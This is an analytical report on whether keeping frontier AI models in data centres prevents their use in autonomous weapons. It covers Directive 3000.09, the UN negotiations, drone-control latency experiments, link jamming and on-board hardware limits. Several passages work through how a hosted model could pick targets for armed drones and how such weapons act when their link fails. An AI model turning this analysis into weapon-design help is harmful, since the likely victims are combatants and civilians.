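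Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, distinguished who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He thought the memorandum settled the first question in the government's favour, but it left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. Dorsey and colleagues also asked who interprets the law when a company and the military disagree. They added that there is little law specific to military AI and the United States has opposed creating more.

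### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's rules for judging a weapon, set out in Directive 3000.09, require that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every strike. A commander might exercise enough judgment by understanding how a weapon behaves and deciding where, when and for how long to use it.

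The directive also requires rigorous testing. The military must have good reason to believe that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Operators need clear ways to switch the weapon's functions on and off. Testing continues after the first operational trials, because a later software change could damage a safety feature.

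Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The officials check the plans for human judgement and testing, and lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

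Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

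The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, seems to fit the exemption for defending crewed ships. Horowitz said an operator can switch on its algorithm when too many missiles are approaching, and it then targets and hits them automatically. He said about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

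None of these requirements depends on hosting. A loitering munition that searches for tanks could carry its model on board or take instructions from a model in a data centre. If the distant model counts as part of the weapon system, both versions need the same two approvals. Hosting does, however, affect the weapon's reliability and the engineering questions its designers face. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications, so the designers of the remote version would need to show what it does when the link drops. They would also need to retest it when the host changed the model. The on-board version would need better protection against an enemy who recovered it.

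### Why hosting may be the wrong test

A cloud-only rule prohibits some harmless uses, such as an unarmed supply drone using an on-board model to navigate around a hill. The directive, by contrast, does not apply to unarmed platforms. The cloud-only rule would also allow a hosted model to choose targets and send them straight to armed drones. A rule about what the weapon does would cover those drones, as long as it treated the model and the aircraft as one system.

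Simple rules often prohibit some harmless uses, and a developer may accept this because the location of the weights is easier to check than a customer's intentions. Failing to prohibit harmful uses is more serious, because the rule exists to prevent them.

Horowitz mainly argues that people are already legally responsible for the use of force, whether they use a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous weapon. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. He said these duties come from the law of war and the Pentagon's guidance on the use of force, while the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons. On this view, moving a model from a drone to a data centre does not change who is responsible for the attack. Even a drone swarm would need a responsible person to activate it.

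He also thinks armed forces have strong incentives to get this right, because unreliable weapons endanger the troops who use them. He thinks today's large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons, and that a weapon that relied on one would struggle to pass the Pentagon's review even if the model could run on board. If he is right, the review would stop the same weapon that a cloud-only rule is meant to prevent. But the incentive is probably weaker where a mistake would kill foreign civilians without harming the weapon's own side. Horowitz also acknowledged that it is hard to work out how to test language models for safety-critical uses.

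Horowitz still found the distinction between cloud and edge reasonable "at least at a high level", given the current state of the technology. This is consistent with judging the weapon instead of the hosting, since hosting may be a useful sign of what a model can do today without being the reason a weapon is acceptable.

### Objections to relying on the directive

The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, and the June memorandum ordered an update. The military's revised targeting doctrine already says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine's statement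 about future warfare.

In September, Hegseth also told the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and not to repeat safety reviews unless a material change created new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo is only weak evidence about other weapons, since it concerned defences against drones and did not change the rules for using them.

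Defenders of the directive can point out that its main standard has lasted. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) noted that the wording on human judgement did not change in the 2023 revision and had been central to the American position at the United Nations. An official called that revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme. The law of war would still apply without the directive.

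Schneider asked Horowitz what good such rules would do if a secretary told commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general remained. Horowitz answered that the problem would then be whether the Pentagon obeys the law, and that this would be a reason not to do business with it at all. That seems too demanding, since a company could reasonably trust a customer to use its software for logistics but not for autonomous weapons.

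Nguyen's proposal that Congress write the revised rules into law is a better reply, because the department could not then change them on its own. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

Critics also object that nobody has defined "appropriate". The Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 text again failed to clarify the term, and Human Rights Watch called it a missed opportunity to remove an ambiguity. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew can't approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, while an operator often has time to approve a strike by a drone looking for vehicles near a town. The Pentagon could still set a minimum, or give examples, without requiring the same amount of human involvement for every weapon. For now, senior officials have to decide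 what is appropriate for each weapon, with advice from a working group of only government employees. Outsiders therefore have little opportunity to judge whether the standard is demanding.

The directive also bans no class of weapon, so an autonomous weapon that targets people could receive approval. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That ban would probably still allow the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles, although the directive's defenders might object that a ban would remove useful defensive systems like it.

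The directive's limited scope may be a bigger problem. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone use abroad. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only ranks targets for an officer would presumably escape the senior review. Horowitz's worry about people trusting dashboards too much concerns similar software, such as Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for commanders and may make increasingly specific recommendations. He warned that senior leaders are not necessarily subject to the same training and procedures as troops. Judging only the weapon can therefore miss the same earlier decisions that a cloud-only rule misses.

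A developer has another reason to want a hosting rule. It may be able to find out where its model runs, but it has no formal role in the Pentagon's weapon reviews and would have to trust their results. Judging the weapon may be the right approach for a government even if a supplier can't do it.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A December 2025 draft, quoted by Dorsey and colleagues, describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons that work together with "technological components" to identify, choose and attack a target, while no human operator intervenes in those tasks. The description does not mention hosting. It also fits a drone working with a distant model better than the Pentagon's definition does, because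 the components need not be in the same aircraft.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report set out elements for an international instrument but left open whether that instrument should be legally binding.

American and Russian diplomats had first removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a clause on ethics, and a provision for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The article relayed a *Washington Post* report based on three people familiar with the talks. None of these reported changes concerned where the software runs, but they weaken the American case for judging the weapon,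 because such a judgement should examine reliability and human oversight. The United States could reply that its own directive already requires testing and human judgement, but that directive does not bind other countries.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, but Russia obstructed tighter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing *The Guardian*. Because the convention works by consensus, these objections prevented a mandate for a binding treaty.

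The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. The work is due to continue until 2028. In the meantime, autonomous weapons remain subject to the existing law of war and to national policies such as the Pentagon's directive.

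## Whether a model in a data centre can direct a moving machine

OpenAI's first premise was that a fully autonomous weapon needs its model at the edge. Researchers can test parts of that claim without a weapon. Since 2025, several groups have used models on distant or nearby servers to control robot arms and small drones, and published how long each step took and how often the machine did what they asked. Whether a remote model's answers arrive in time depends mainly on which of the machine's decisions the model makes.

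### Layers of control

A drone's control system works in layers. The lowest layer, stabilisation, keeps the drone in the air. A four-rotor drone tips over without constant correction, so a small flight controller reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors, often hundreds of times a second. The middle layer, guidance, picks the next stretch of path and steers round obstacles, from a few times to dozens of times a second. The top layer sets the task, such as which building to inspect, and may not need to change it for seconds or minutes.

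| Layer | Example of a decision | Typical time between decisions | Can a remote model make it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stabilisation | Speed up two rotors to correct a tilt | 0.001 to 0.01 seconds | No |
| Guidance | Turn to pass a tree | 0.02 to 0.5 seconds | Sometimes, over a short and fast link |
| Choice of task | Go to the red car | A few seconds to minutes | Yes, while the link lasts |

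*Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026), a paper on robot arms run from the cloud, shows that an arm moves in jerks when the model is too slow for its layer of control. The arm's own controller adjusts the motors 500 to 1,000 times a second, and nobody proposes to move that work elsewhere. But the controller also needs a new target point every 20 to 100 milliseconds. If the round trip to a cloud model takes longer than that, the controller runs out of points, which causes the jerks.

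Drone designers deal with the delay by giving the remote model decisions that are needed less often. In the simulated drone network of *Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs* (2026), a large remote model takes 2.55 seconds to answer, while the flight loop runs every 0.05 seconds, so a drone would go through about 51 steps of the loop before the answer arrived. The researchers had the remote model coordinate the drones every five seconds and left the flying to software on each drone.

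Human pilots rely on the same division of labour, directing the drone from the ground while the flight controller keeps it balanced. Language models can already use a similar interface. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) connected several of them to ArduPilot and PX4, two common open-source autopilots, and scored 863 trial missions. The flight controller balances the drone without running a frontier model, so the need for on-board stabilisation is not a reason to put one on board.

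### Where the delay comes from

A remote model always works from an old picture. The camera captures an image, the drone compresses it, the link carries it to the server, the model produces an answer, the link carries the answer back, and the drone starts to act. The total delay is the sum of these stages:

T = t(sense) + t(encode) + t(send) + t(infer) + t(return) + t(act)

A drone flying at v metres a second travels v × T metres during a delay of T seconds. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), it travels 5 metres during a 0.25-second delay and 40 metres during a 2-second delay.

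Sending the picture and running the model usually take most of the time. In *Fly0*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) timed a real drone that sent pictures to a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. On average, compressing a picture took 2 milliseconds, sending it took 15 and running the model took 612. The drone's computer took another 8 milliseconds to turn the answer into a destination. The total was about 0.64 seconds, 96% of it spent running the model.

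Their link was fast, however. The time to send a picture is roughly its size divided by the link's data rate, plus the time the signal takes to travel. Their pictures were 86 kilobytes, or 688 kilobits, so sending one in 15 milliseconds implies a rate of about 46 megabits a second. Sending the same picture would take 0.14 seconds at 5 megabits a second and almost 7 seconds at 100 kilobits a second.

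Some drones have slow data links. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) describes one with a field radio of about 100 kilobits a second, which took 8 seconds to send a single picture. Three hosted OpenAI models then took another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer. The paper gives this 10-second round trip as the reason for running everything on board. Compression could have shortened it. Xu and colleagues compressed a larger picture to 41 kilobytes, which the same radio could send in a little over 3 seconds, though that would still be a long time for a drone in flight.

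Continuous video needs far more capacity than occasional pictures. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), which measured satellite and 5G links on the move, used 5 megabits a second as the rate for high-resolution live video in emergencies. A hundred drones sending such video would need 500 megabits a second. If each sent one 86-kilobyte picture every one or two seconds, they would need only about 34 to 69 megabits a second. The pictures are probably enough for a model that chooses tasks, but a model that steers needs something closer to video.

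A satellite link can add less than a tenth of a second to the round trip. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) measured SpaceX's satellite internet service from Oulu in Finland, where the terminal was using ground stations in Germany or Belgium. The median round trip to a server in Helsinki was 85 milliseconds, compared with 15 by land. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 1.4 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. The delay varies, though. Starlink hands connections over every 15 seconds, according to *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026), and a moving terminal may also switch between beams.

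Frontier models add much more delay than the satellite link. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four frontier models flew drones, and each step took 1.4 to 3.5 seconds even with extended reasoning at its lowest setting. Smaller, specialised models respond faster. In *ActiveFly-Bench* (2026), one full control cycle took about 0.39 seconds over Wi-Fi at 5 megabits a second, including 0.12 seconds for the picture and 0.25 seconds for inference.

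Ordinary software can also cause long delays. In the *SatNav* (2026) flight tests, inference took 0.25 seconds, but forwarding the video from the drone's hand controller to a workstation over Wi-Fi took 3 to 5 seconds. Much of that delay was buffering, which better engineering could presumably reduce.

The table converts these delays into distance for a drone flying at 20 metres a second.

| Tested system | Delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
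| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised model, 5 Mbit/s Wi-Fi (*ActiveFly-Bench*) | 0.39 s | 8 m |
| Mid-sized model on a server, fast link (Xu and colleagues) | 0.64 s | 13 m |
| Frontier models, before link delays (Park and colleagues) | 1.4–3.5 s | 28–70 m |
| Small model on a workstation, buffered video (*SatNav*) | 3.25–5.25 s | 65–105 m |
| Hosted models, slow field radio (*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*) | about 10 s | 200 m |

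How much the delay affects accuracy depends on what the model sends back. An instruction such as "turn left" may be wrong when it arrives, because the drone has moved on. But if the model marks a parked car in the picture, the drone can work out where the car is on the ground and fly there, with some delay but little loss of accuracy. A car moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 metres during a two-second delay, so something on board has to keep track of it in the meantime.

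### Splitting the work between cloud and robot

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind controlled a two-armed robot with a model that ran mostly in a data centre. The robot did jobs such as folding cloth and opening a folder. The part of the model in the data centre, which the paper calls the backbone, responded in under 0.16 seconds. A small action decoder on the robot's own computer turned the backbone's output into movement commands. Getting from camera image to movement commands took about 0.25 seconds in total.

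A new command every quarter of a second is too slow for smooth movement, so each answer contained a series of small movements, which the robot carried out at 50 a second. It completed 12 or 13 of them while waiting for the next answer. The control rate of 50 a second therefore measures how often the robot moved, which was more often than new pictures affected its behaviour.

With the split design, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of the 20 tasks that the researchers chose, without extra training for particular tasks. The design clearly outperformed two other models that ran on a workstation beside the robot, so the larger model's advantages outweighed the delay.

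The result may not carry over to a frontier model flying a drone. The backbone was a distilled model, meaning a smaller one trained on the outputs of a larger Gemini model, and Google had cut its response time from seconds. The robot also worked on objects that mostly stayed still until it moved them, whereas a drone in wind or a car on a road keeps moving while the model computes its response.

Newer designs tolerate longer delays. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a system trained with random delays added to the cloud model's input. The on-board part learned to combine an outdated plan from the cloud with a current camera image, so the robot never has to stop and wait.

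Both of these designs put part of the trained system on the robot. If OpenAI supplied both the cloud and onboard parts, a cloud-only term would probably rule out the design, because some of OpenAI's weights would be on the robot. The term would not obviously rule out an OpenAI model in the cloud working with another company's onboard software.

### Drones that take orders from a remote model

Park and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud tested the most demanding arrangement, in which a model alone decides every step of a flight. At each step, the model received one picture and an instruction such as "go to the black chair". It could fly towards a point in the picture, turn, pause to think, or declare arrival. Simple software on the drone's side carried out the chosen action. In simulation, ten models each flew 80 missions twice. A mission succeeded if the model declared arrival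 with the target in view and the drone within 5 metres of it outdoors, or 2.5 metres indoors.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, succeeding in 64% of flights, compared with 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 46% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The order was different for moving targets, where the two fastest frontier models did best. But these targets moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second, well below walking pace.

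The researchers then flew a small consumer drone indoors, five times for each model and type of task. Gemini reached the stationary target on all five flights when it started in view, and on four of five when the drone had to find it first. Gemini lost the moving target on all ten attempts, and Claude lost it on eight of ten. A model with only 2 billion weights, which the researchers had trained on drone data, answered in 0.6 seconds and succeeded on five of ten.

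The small model ran on a local server and sent its instructions to the drone by radio, so the test compared a fast remote model with slower remote ones. This makes it weaker evidence for OpenAI's premise than it seems, as does the very small number of flights.

The stop-and-go design probably explains part of the failure. The drone flew up to 1.5 metres in about 2.5 seconds, then waited for the model's next answer. With a 3.5-second wait, it averaged at most 0.25 metres a second, not counting any link delay. The target moved at 0.15 metres a second, so the drone had little speed to spare. A simple on-board tracker that followed the target between answers might have done much better.

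Other experiments suggest that a remote model can steer a machine directly when the model is fast and nearby. The model in *AutoFly* (2026) runs on a server, receives pictures over a local network and sends back speeds and turns, at about 85 milliseconds a frame. In a laboratory flight reported in *AeroAct* (2026), a remote server with an inference delay of about 0.8 seconds guided a drone to a yellow foam mat. Neither experiment used a general-purpose frontier model or a data centre hundreds of kilometres away.

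Xu and colleagues gave the remote model a smaller job. It receives an image every one or two seconds and marks the object named in the instruction. The drone calculates the object's position, stores a destination near it, and uses its own laser scanner to plan a safe path there 50 times a second. If a tree hides the object, the drone keeps flying to the stored destination. Most of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, but they tested ordinary navigation in parks and on a campus.

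In 800 real flights, this arrangement succeeded 63% of the time, against 42% for the best rival method. When the researchers replaced their usual model with GPT-5, the delay doubled to 1.28 seconds, but the success rate in simulation was about the same, at 71% against 70%. This suggests that a delay of a second or so does little harm when a hosted frontier model only chooses where to go.

A slower model can be the better choice. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) compared models that advised a simulated drone while separate software flew it. The slowest model took 5.67 seconds on average and performed best, because its advice was more often right. Before making the suggested turn, the drone went back to where it had taken the picture. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), the drone also slowed down while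 it waited. Going back and slowing down are sensible when inspecting a building, but a drone under fire can't always do either.

Large models performed best when they commanded other models. Park and colleagues had one model direct four simulated drones, each with its own pilot model. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 93% of missions this way, compared with 50% when it flew all four drones itself, partly because producing four actions at once took about 7 seconds, whereas a commander only had to revise its orders occasionally. In the hardest task, the drones had to read three numbers, add them up and fly to the place marked with the sum. With two real drones, Gemini succeeded on five of six attempts and Claude on three. The pilot models were also hosted, so neither they nor the commander ran on the drones in these flights.

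### What war does to the link

None of these experiments included an enemy trying to cut the link. Xu and colleagues came closest by deliberately making their own connection worse. An extra delay of 0.3 seconds reduced the success rate from 63% to 60%, and an extra second reduced it to 55%. Losing 5% of the data packets reduced it to 59%. Losing the cloud service for 10 seconds reduced it to 54% and raised collisions from 7% of flights to 11%. The researchers call their system tolerant of delay but not independent of communication, which seems fair.

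In Ukraine, both sides jam radio links by flooding receivers with noise so that they can't pick out the signal. The homing drones that Horowitz described are a response to this. A delay also does the most harm on the final approach, because little distance is left to correct a mistake. But these drones are weak evidence that choosing a target needs an on-board model too, since the target can be chosen earlier and from farther away.

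A satellite terminal keeps a drone in contact with its operator far beyond the range of ordinary radio, over a link that is harder to jam. Starlink's resistance to jamming has made it important for Ukraine's long-range attack drones, according to Mint's *Ukraine says SpaceX’s Starlink curbs without warning hamper drone strikes on Russia*, which drew on Reuters. Russia put Starlink terminals on its own attack drones to get past Ukrainian jamming, as Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been ‘cut off’*. A Starlink connection could presumably also carry pictures from a drone to a data centre.

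In these cases, armed forces on both sides have built weapons that depend on a network, because the link works often enough to be worth having. This counts against the simple argument that a drone can't rely on a network in wartime.

A satellite operator can cut a machine's link to a data centre. In February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian Starlink terminals and let only approved ones work in Ukraine. Earlier in the year, it had limited terminals to 75 km/h, according to Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*. Ukraine had asked for both measures.

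On 14 October, SpaceX placed new restrictions, without warning, on Ukrainian drones that use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. It limited the service to 160 km/h, which disrupted mid-range strikes and the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starlink service in Ukraine 'restored,' Defense Ministry source says*. A Ukrainian source said the next day that the service was working again, but the defence ministry did not report normal speeds, of more than 400 km/h, until 24 October, according to Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

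It is still unclear who ordered the restrictions. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, said the company had throttled the civilian service because Ukraine had used it for offensive strikes, which violated its terms of service. He said the American government controlled any changes to Starshield, according to Business Standard's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed curbs after Ukraine service restored*. Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the administration was involved.

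There may have been an earlier case. Reuters' *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* cites three people who said Musk had coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and reports that Ukrainian surveillance drones lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it.

The Pentagon has more influence over SpaceX than Ukraine does, but it can't prevent every Starlink failure. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage that didn't involve jamming left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. A weapon that used a hosted model over such a link would depend on both the model provider and the network operator, and either could stop it deliberately or by accident.

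### Many decisions, one link

A link that usually works can still be too unreliable for a mission that needs it many times. Suppose a drone needs 20 answers from a remote model, and the link is up with probability 0.95 each time. If failures are independent, the chance that the link is up all 20 times is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a link that works about 99.5% of the time.

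Retrying helps a great deal if the drone can wait. With one retry allowed, a decision fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing all 20 decisions then rises to about 95%. A drone inspecting a bridge can easily wait a few seconds for a second attempt, but one closing on a moving vehicle often doesn't have that time.

Real failures also tend to come in clusters, for example when a drone flies behind a hill or into the range of a jammer. Clustering makes a flight without failures more likely. In the extreme case, where the link either works for the entire flight or not at all, the chance of such a flight is 95% instead of 36%. But clustering also makes retries less useful, since a jammer that blocked one request will probably block the next.

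Designers can reduce the number of decisions that need the link. A drone steered by a cloud model might need an answer every second, while one that uses the model only to choose a destination might need a single answer in a ten-minute flight. A robot can also plan to send its requests from places where the signal is good. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) treats the location of the robot's next cloud request as something to choose in this way. The 36% figure applies less as requests become fewer and better timed.

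### When the link fails

Every drone with a remote controller needs a rule for what to do when the instructions stop. It can hover, return to its starting point, land, or continue with its last instruction. The drone used by Xu and colleagues kept flying to its last valid destination for up to 4 seconds and then hovered. After 10 seconds without a new destination, it returned to its starting point or landed.

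The time limit matters because old orders become dangerous. In the outage tests, 61% of the collisions and near misses happened when the stored destination was more than 4 seconds old. The planner limited the drone to 4 metres a second, so it could travel about 16 metres in that time. At 20 metres a second, it could travel 80 metres.

In October, one Ukrainian corps said that drones flying at 110 to 120 km/h lost their connections for 10 to 20 seconds. The drones "kept moving" but became harder to control. At those speeds, a drone travels roughly 300 to 670 metres before its operator can reach it again.

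The safer rule is for a remotely directed weapon to hover or return home when its link fails, which ends its attack. But an enemy could then use a jammer to stop every drone attack. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let the weapon continue without the link, which requires autonomy on board.

How much the drone must do on its own depends on the last order it received. If the order was to fly to a fixed point on the map, the drone needs only to navigate, much like an older guided missile. If the order was to hit one particular truck, the drone has to recognise and follow that truck. If the order was to attack any tank in an area, the drone has to choose its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, whatever the hosted model does. An order can also cover the whole flight, as when a model helps write a plan before departure.

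If the hosted model, rather than a person, had picked the truck and the link then failed, the attack would continue. Nobody could call it off, because anyone supervising remotely would be cut off along with the model. OpenAI treats dependence on a link as a safeguard, but it is one only if losing the link stops the weapon.

### Where the premise holds and where it fails

Cloud-only deployment does limit a model's use for decisions that can't wait. No remote model will balance a drone, and a frontier model that takes two seconds to answer can't steer one safely through trees at 20 metres a second. A weapon that has to chase a dodging vehicle or finish its attack despite jamming needs capable software on board. Many of the weapons armies want near the front are of this kind.

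A model in a data centre could make slower decisions for a drone over a working link. It could look at a picture, choose a parked vehicle or a radar station as the target, and send the target's position to a drone several kilometres away. Simpler software on the drone could do the rest. If the model is counted as part of the system, the whole system would be autonomous, because no operator would have selected the target. The model's task would be close to the commander's role, in which hosted frontier models have done best.

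Park and colleagues' experiments are far from showing that such a weapon would work well. Five successes in six attempts, with two small drones indoors, would not satisfy the Pentagon's testing rules. The targets were objects such as chairs and toy planes, and nobody was hiding them. But poor reliability doesn't establish that the model has to run at the edge, since any improvement in accuracy would help the hosted version too.

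As OpenAI could point out, the drone in this example does need computing at the edge to fly and reach its target. But the on-board software need not be OpenAI's model or any other frontier model, so a term that keeps OpenAI's weights in the data centre would not prevent this arrangement.

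## Whether a comparable model can run on board

A promise to keep a frontier model in the data centre makes a difference only if the model could otherwise run on the platform. A small drone may have too little memory, battery power or cooling to run one, while a warship has plenty of each. Whether a comparable model can run on board also depends on what counts as comparable, since a model that matches a frontier model on every task has to be far larger than one that only recognises trucks.

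### Memory and speed

The first limit is memory, which has to hold the model's weights. Engineers call the weights parameters when they count them, so a 20-billion-parameter model has 20 billion weights. The memory they need is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train a model at 16 bits per parameter, then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits for everyday use. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so 20 billion parameters need 10 gigabytes (GB) of memory and 120 billion need 60 GB. The total requirement is somewhat higher because the computer also has to hold its other software and the intermediate results for the text and pictures the model is processing.

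Speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the chip can read from memory each second. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, the chip has to read every weight it uses. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A data centre processes many users' requests together, so each read of the model's weights from memory serves many requests. A drone usually has only its own request to process, so memory bandwidth limits it more.

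Nvidia's Jetson Thor is one of the most powerful computers sold for robots. It has 128 GB of memory and a power limit of 130 watts, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025). Its memory bandwidth is about 273 GB per second, according to Electronic Design's *Jetson Thor Delivers Edge AI Performance to Physical Systems*.

Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces how much data must be read but not how much must be stored. The French company Mistral AI publishes the weights of two such models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes one with 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. The other, released in November, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The table applies the two formulas to these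 models and to two that use all their weights for every token.

| Model, at 4 bits | Memory for weights | Read per token | Speed ceiling on Thor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 billion parameters, all active | 10 GB | 10 GB | 27 tokens a second |
| 120 billion parameters, all active | 60 GB | 60 GB | 4.6 tokens a second |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 GB | 3 GB | 91 tokens a second |
| Mistral Large 4 | 525 GB | 26 GB | Does not fit |

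An ordinary 120-billion-parameter model fits on Thor but would need about 9 seconds to write a 40-token answer, which Mistral Small 4 could write in under half a second. Frontier models also often write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 1,000 tokens would take even Mistral Small 4 at least 11 seconds.

A model processes a picture faster than it writes about it, because the chip can handle all the input tokens together, so computing speed sets the limit instead of memory bandwidth. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a 20-billion-parameter model needs about 40 trillion operations for a picture of 1,000 tokens. Thor could do this in about 0.04 seconds at its theoretical peak, though it might take several times as long in practice. If a drone needs only a short instruction from each picture, an onboard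 model could therefore produce it in about a second. The hosted frontier models that Park and colleagues tested took 1.4 to 3.5 seconds, not counting transmission time.

Mistral Large 4 needs four times as much memory as Thor has. Five Thor modules could hold its weights, but together they would draw up to 650 watts and would have to exchange data for every token. A model this large is better suited to data-centre hardware. Even its smaller predecessor, with 675 billion parameters, needs a full node of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips at 4-bit precision, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*. A node is a single server, usually with eight such chips, and can draw around 10 kilowatts.

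Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their sizes. A table of models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a size for only one closed model, the original GPT-4. It lists 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would need 900 GB of memory. Today's frontier models may be larger or smaller, but they would probably not fit on a single Thor.

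Nvidia's newer robot computers have less memory. In July 2026, Nvidia announced the T3000, with 32 GB, and the T2000, with 16 GB, both due in early 2027. The T3000 is about half the size and power of the T5000, the module in the original Thor kit, but has the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia says the T3000 and T5000 run language and vision models at similar speeds, as the second formula predicts for any model that fits on both.

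The T3000 could hold the 20-billion-parameter model with room to spare, but not Mistral Small 4. The T2000, which is rated at 40 watts (Digital Citizen, *NVIDIA launches Jetson Thor T3000 and T2000 for humanoid robots*), could barely hold the smaller model. In August, Nvidia also doubled the computing power of its entry-level robotics board (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2*). These products make it cheaper to run small models in more machines, but they don't make it any more feasible to run a trillion-parameter model on a drone.

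Price is part of the reason. Nvidia recommends the T3000 partly to save money while memory is expensive. Cost matters even more for a loitering munition, which destroys its own computer when it strikes.

### Power, heat and weight

Thor can draw more power than a small drone needs to stay in the air. Suppose a quadcopter weighs 1 kilogram, uses 110 watts to hover and has a 75-watt-hour battery, which keeps it up for about 41 minutes. Its owner then adds a computer that draws 40 watts, the bottom of Thor's range, and weighs 300 grams with its cooling. With the same rotors, the ideal power for hovering rises with weight to the power of 1.5:

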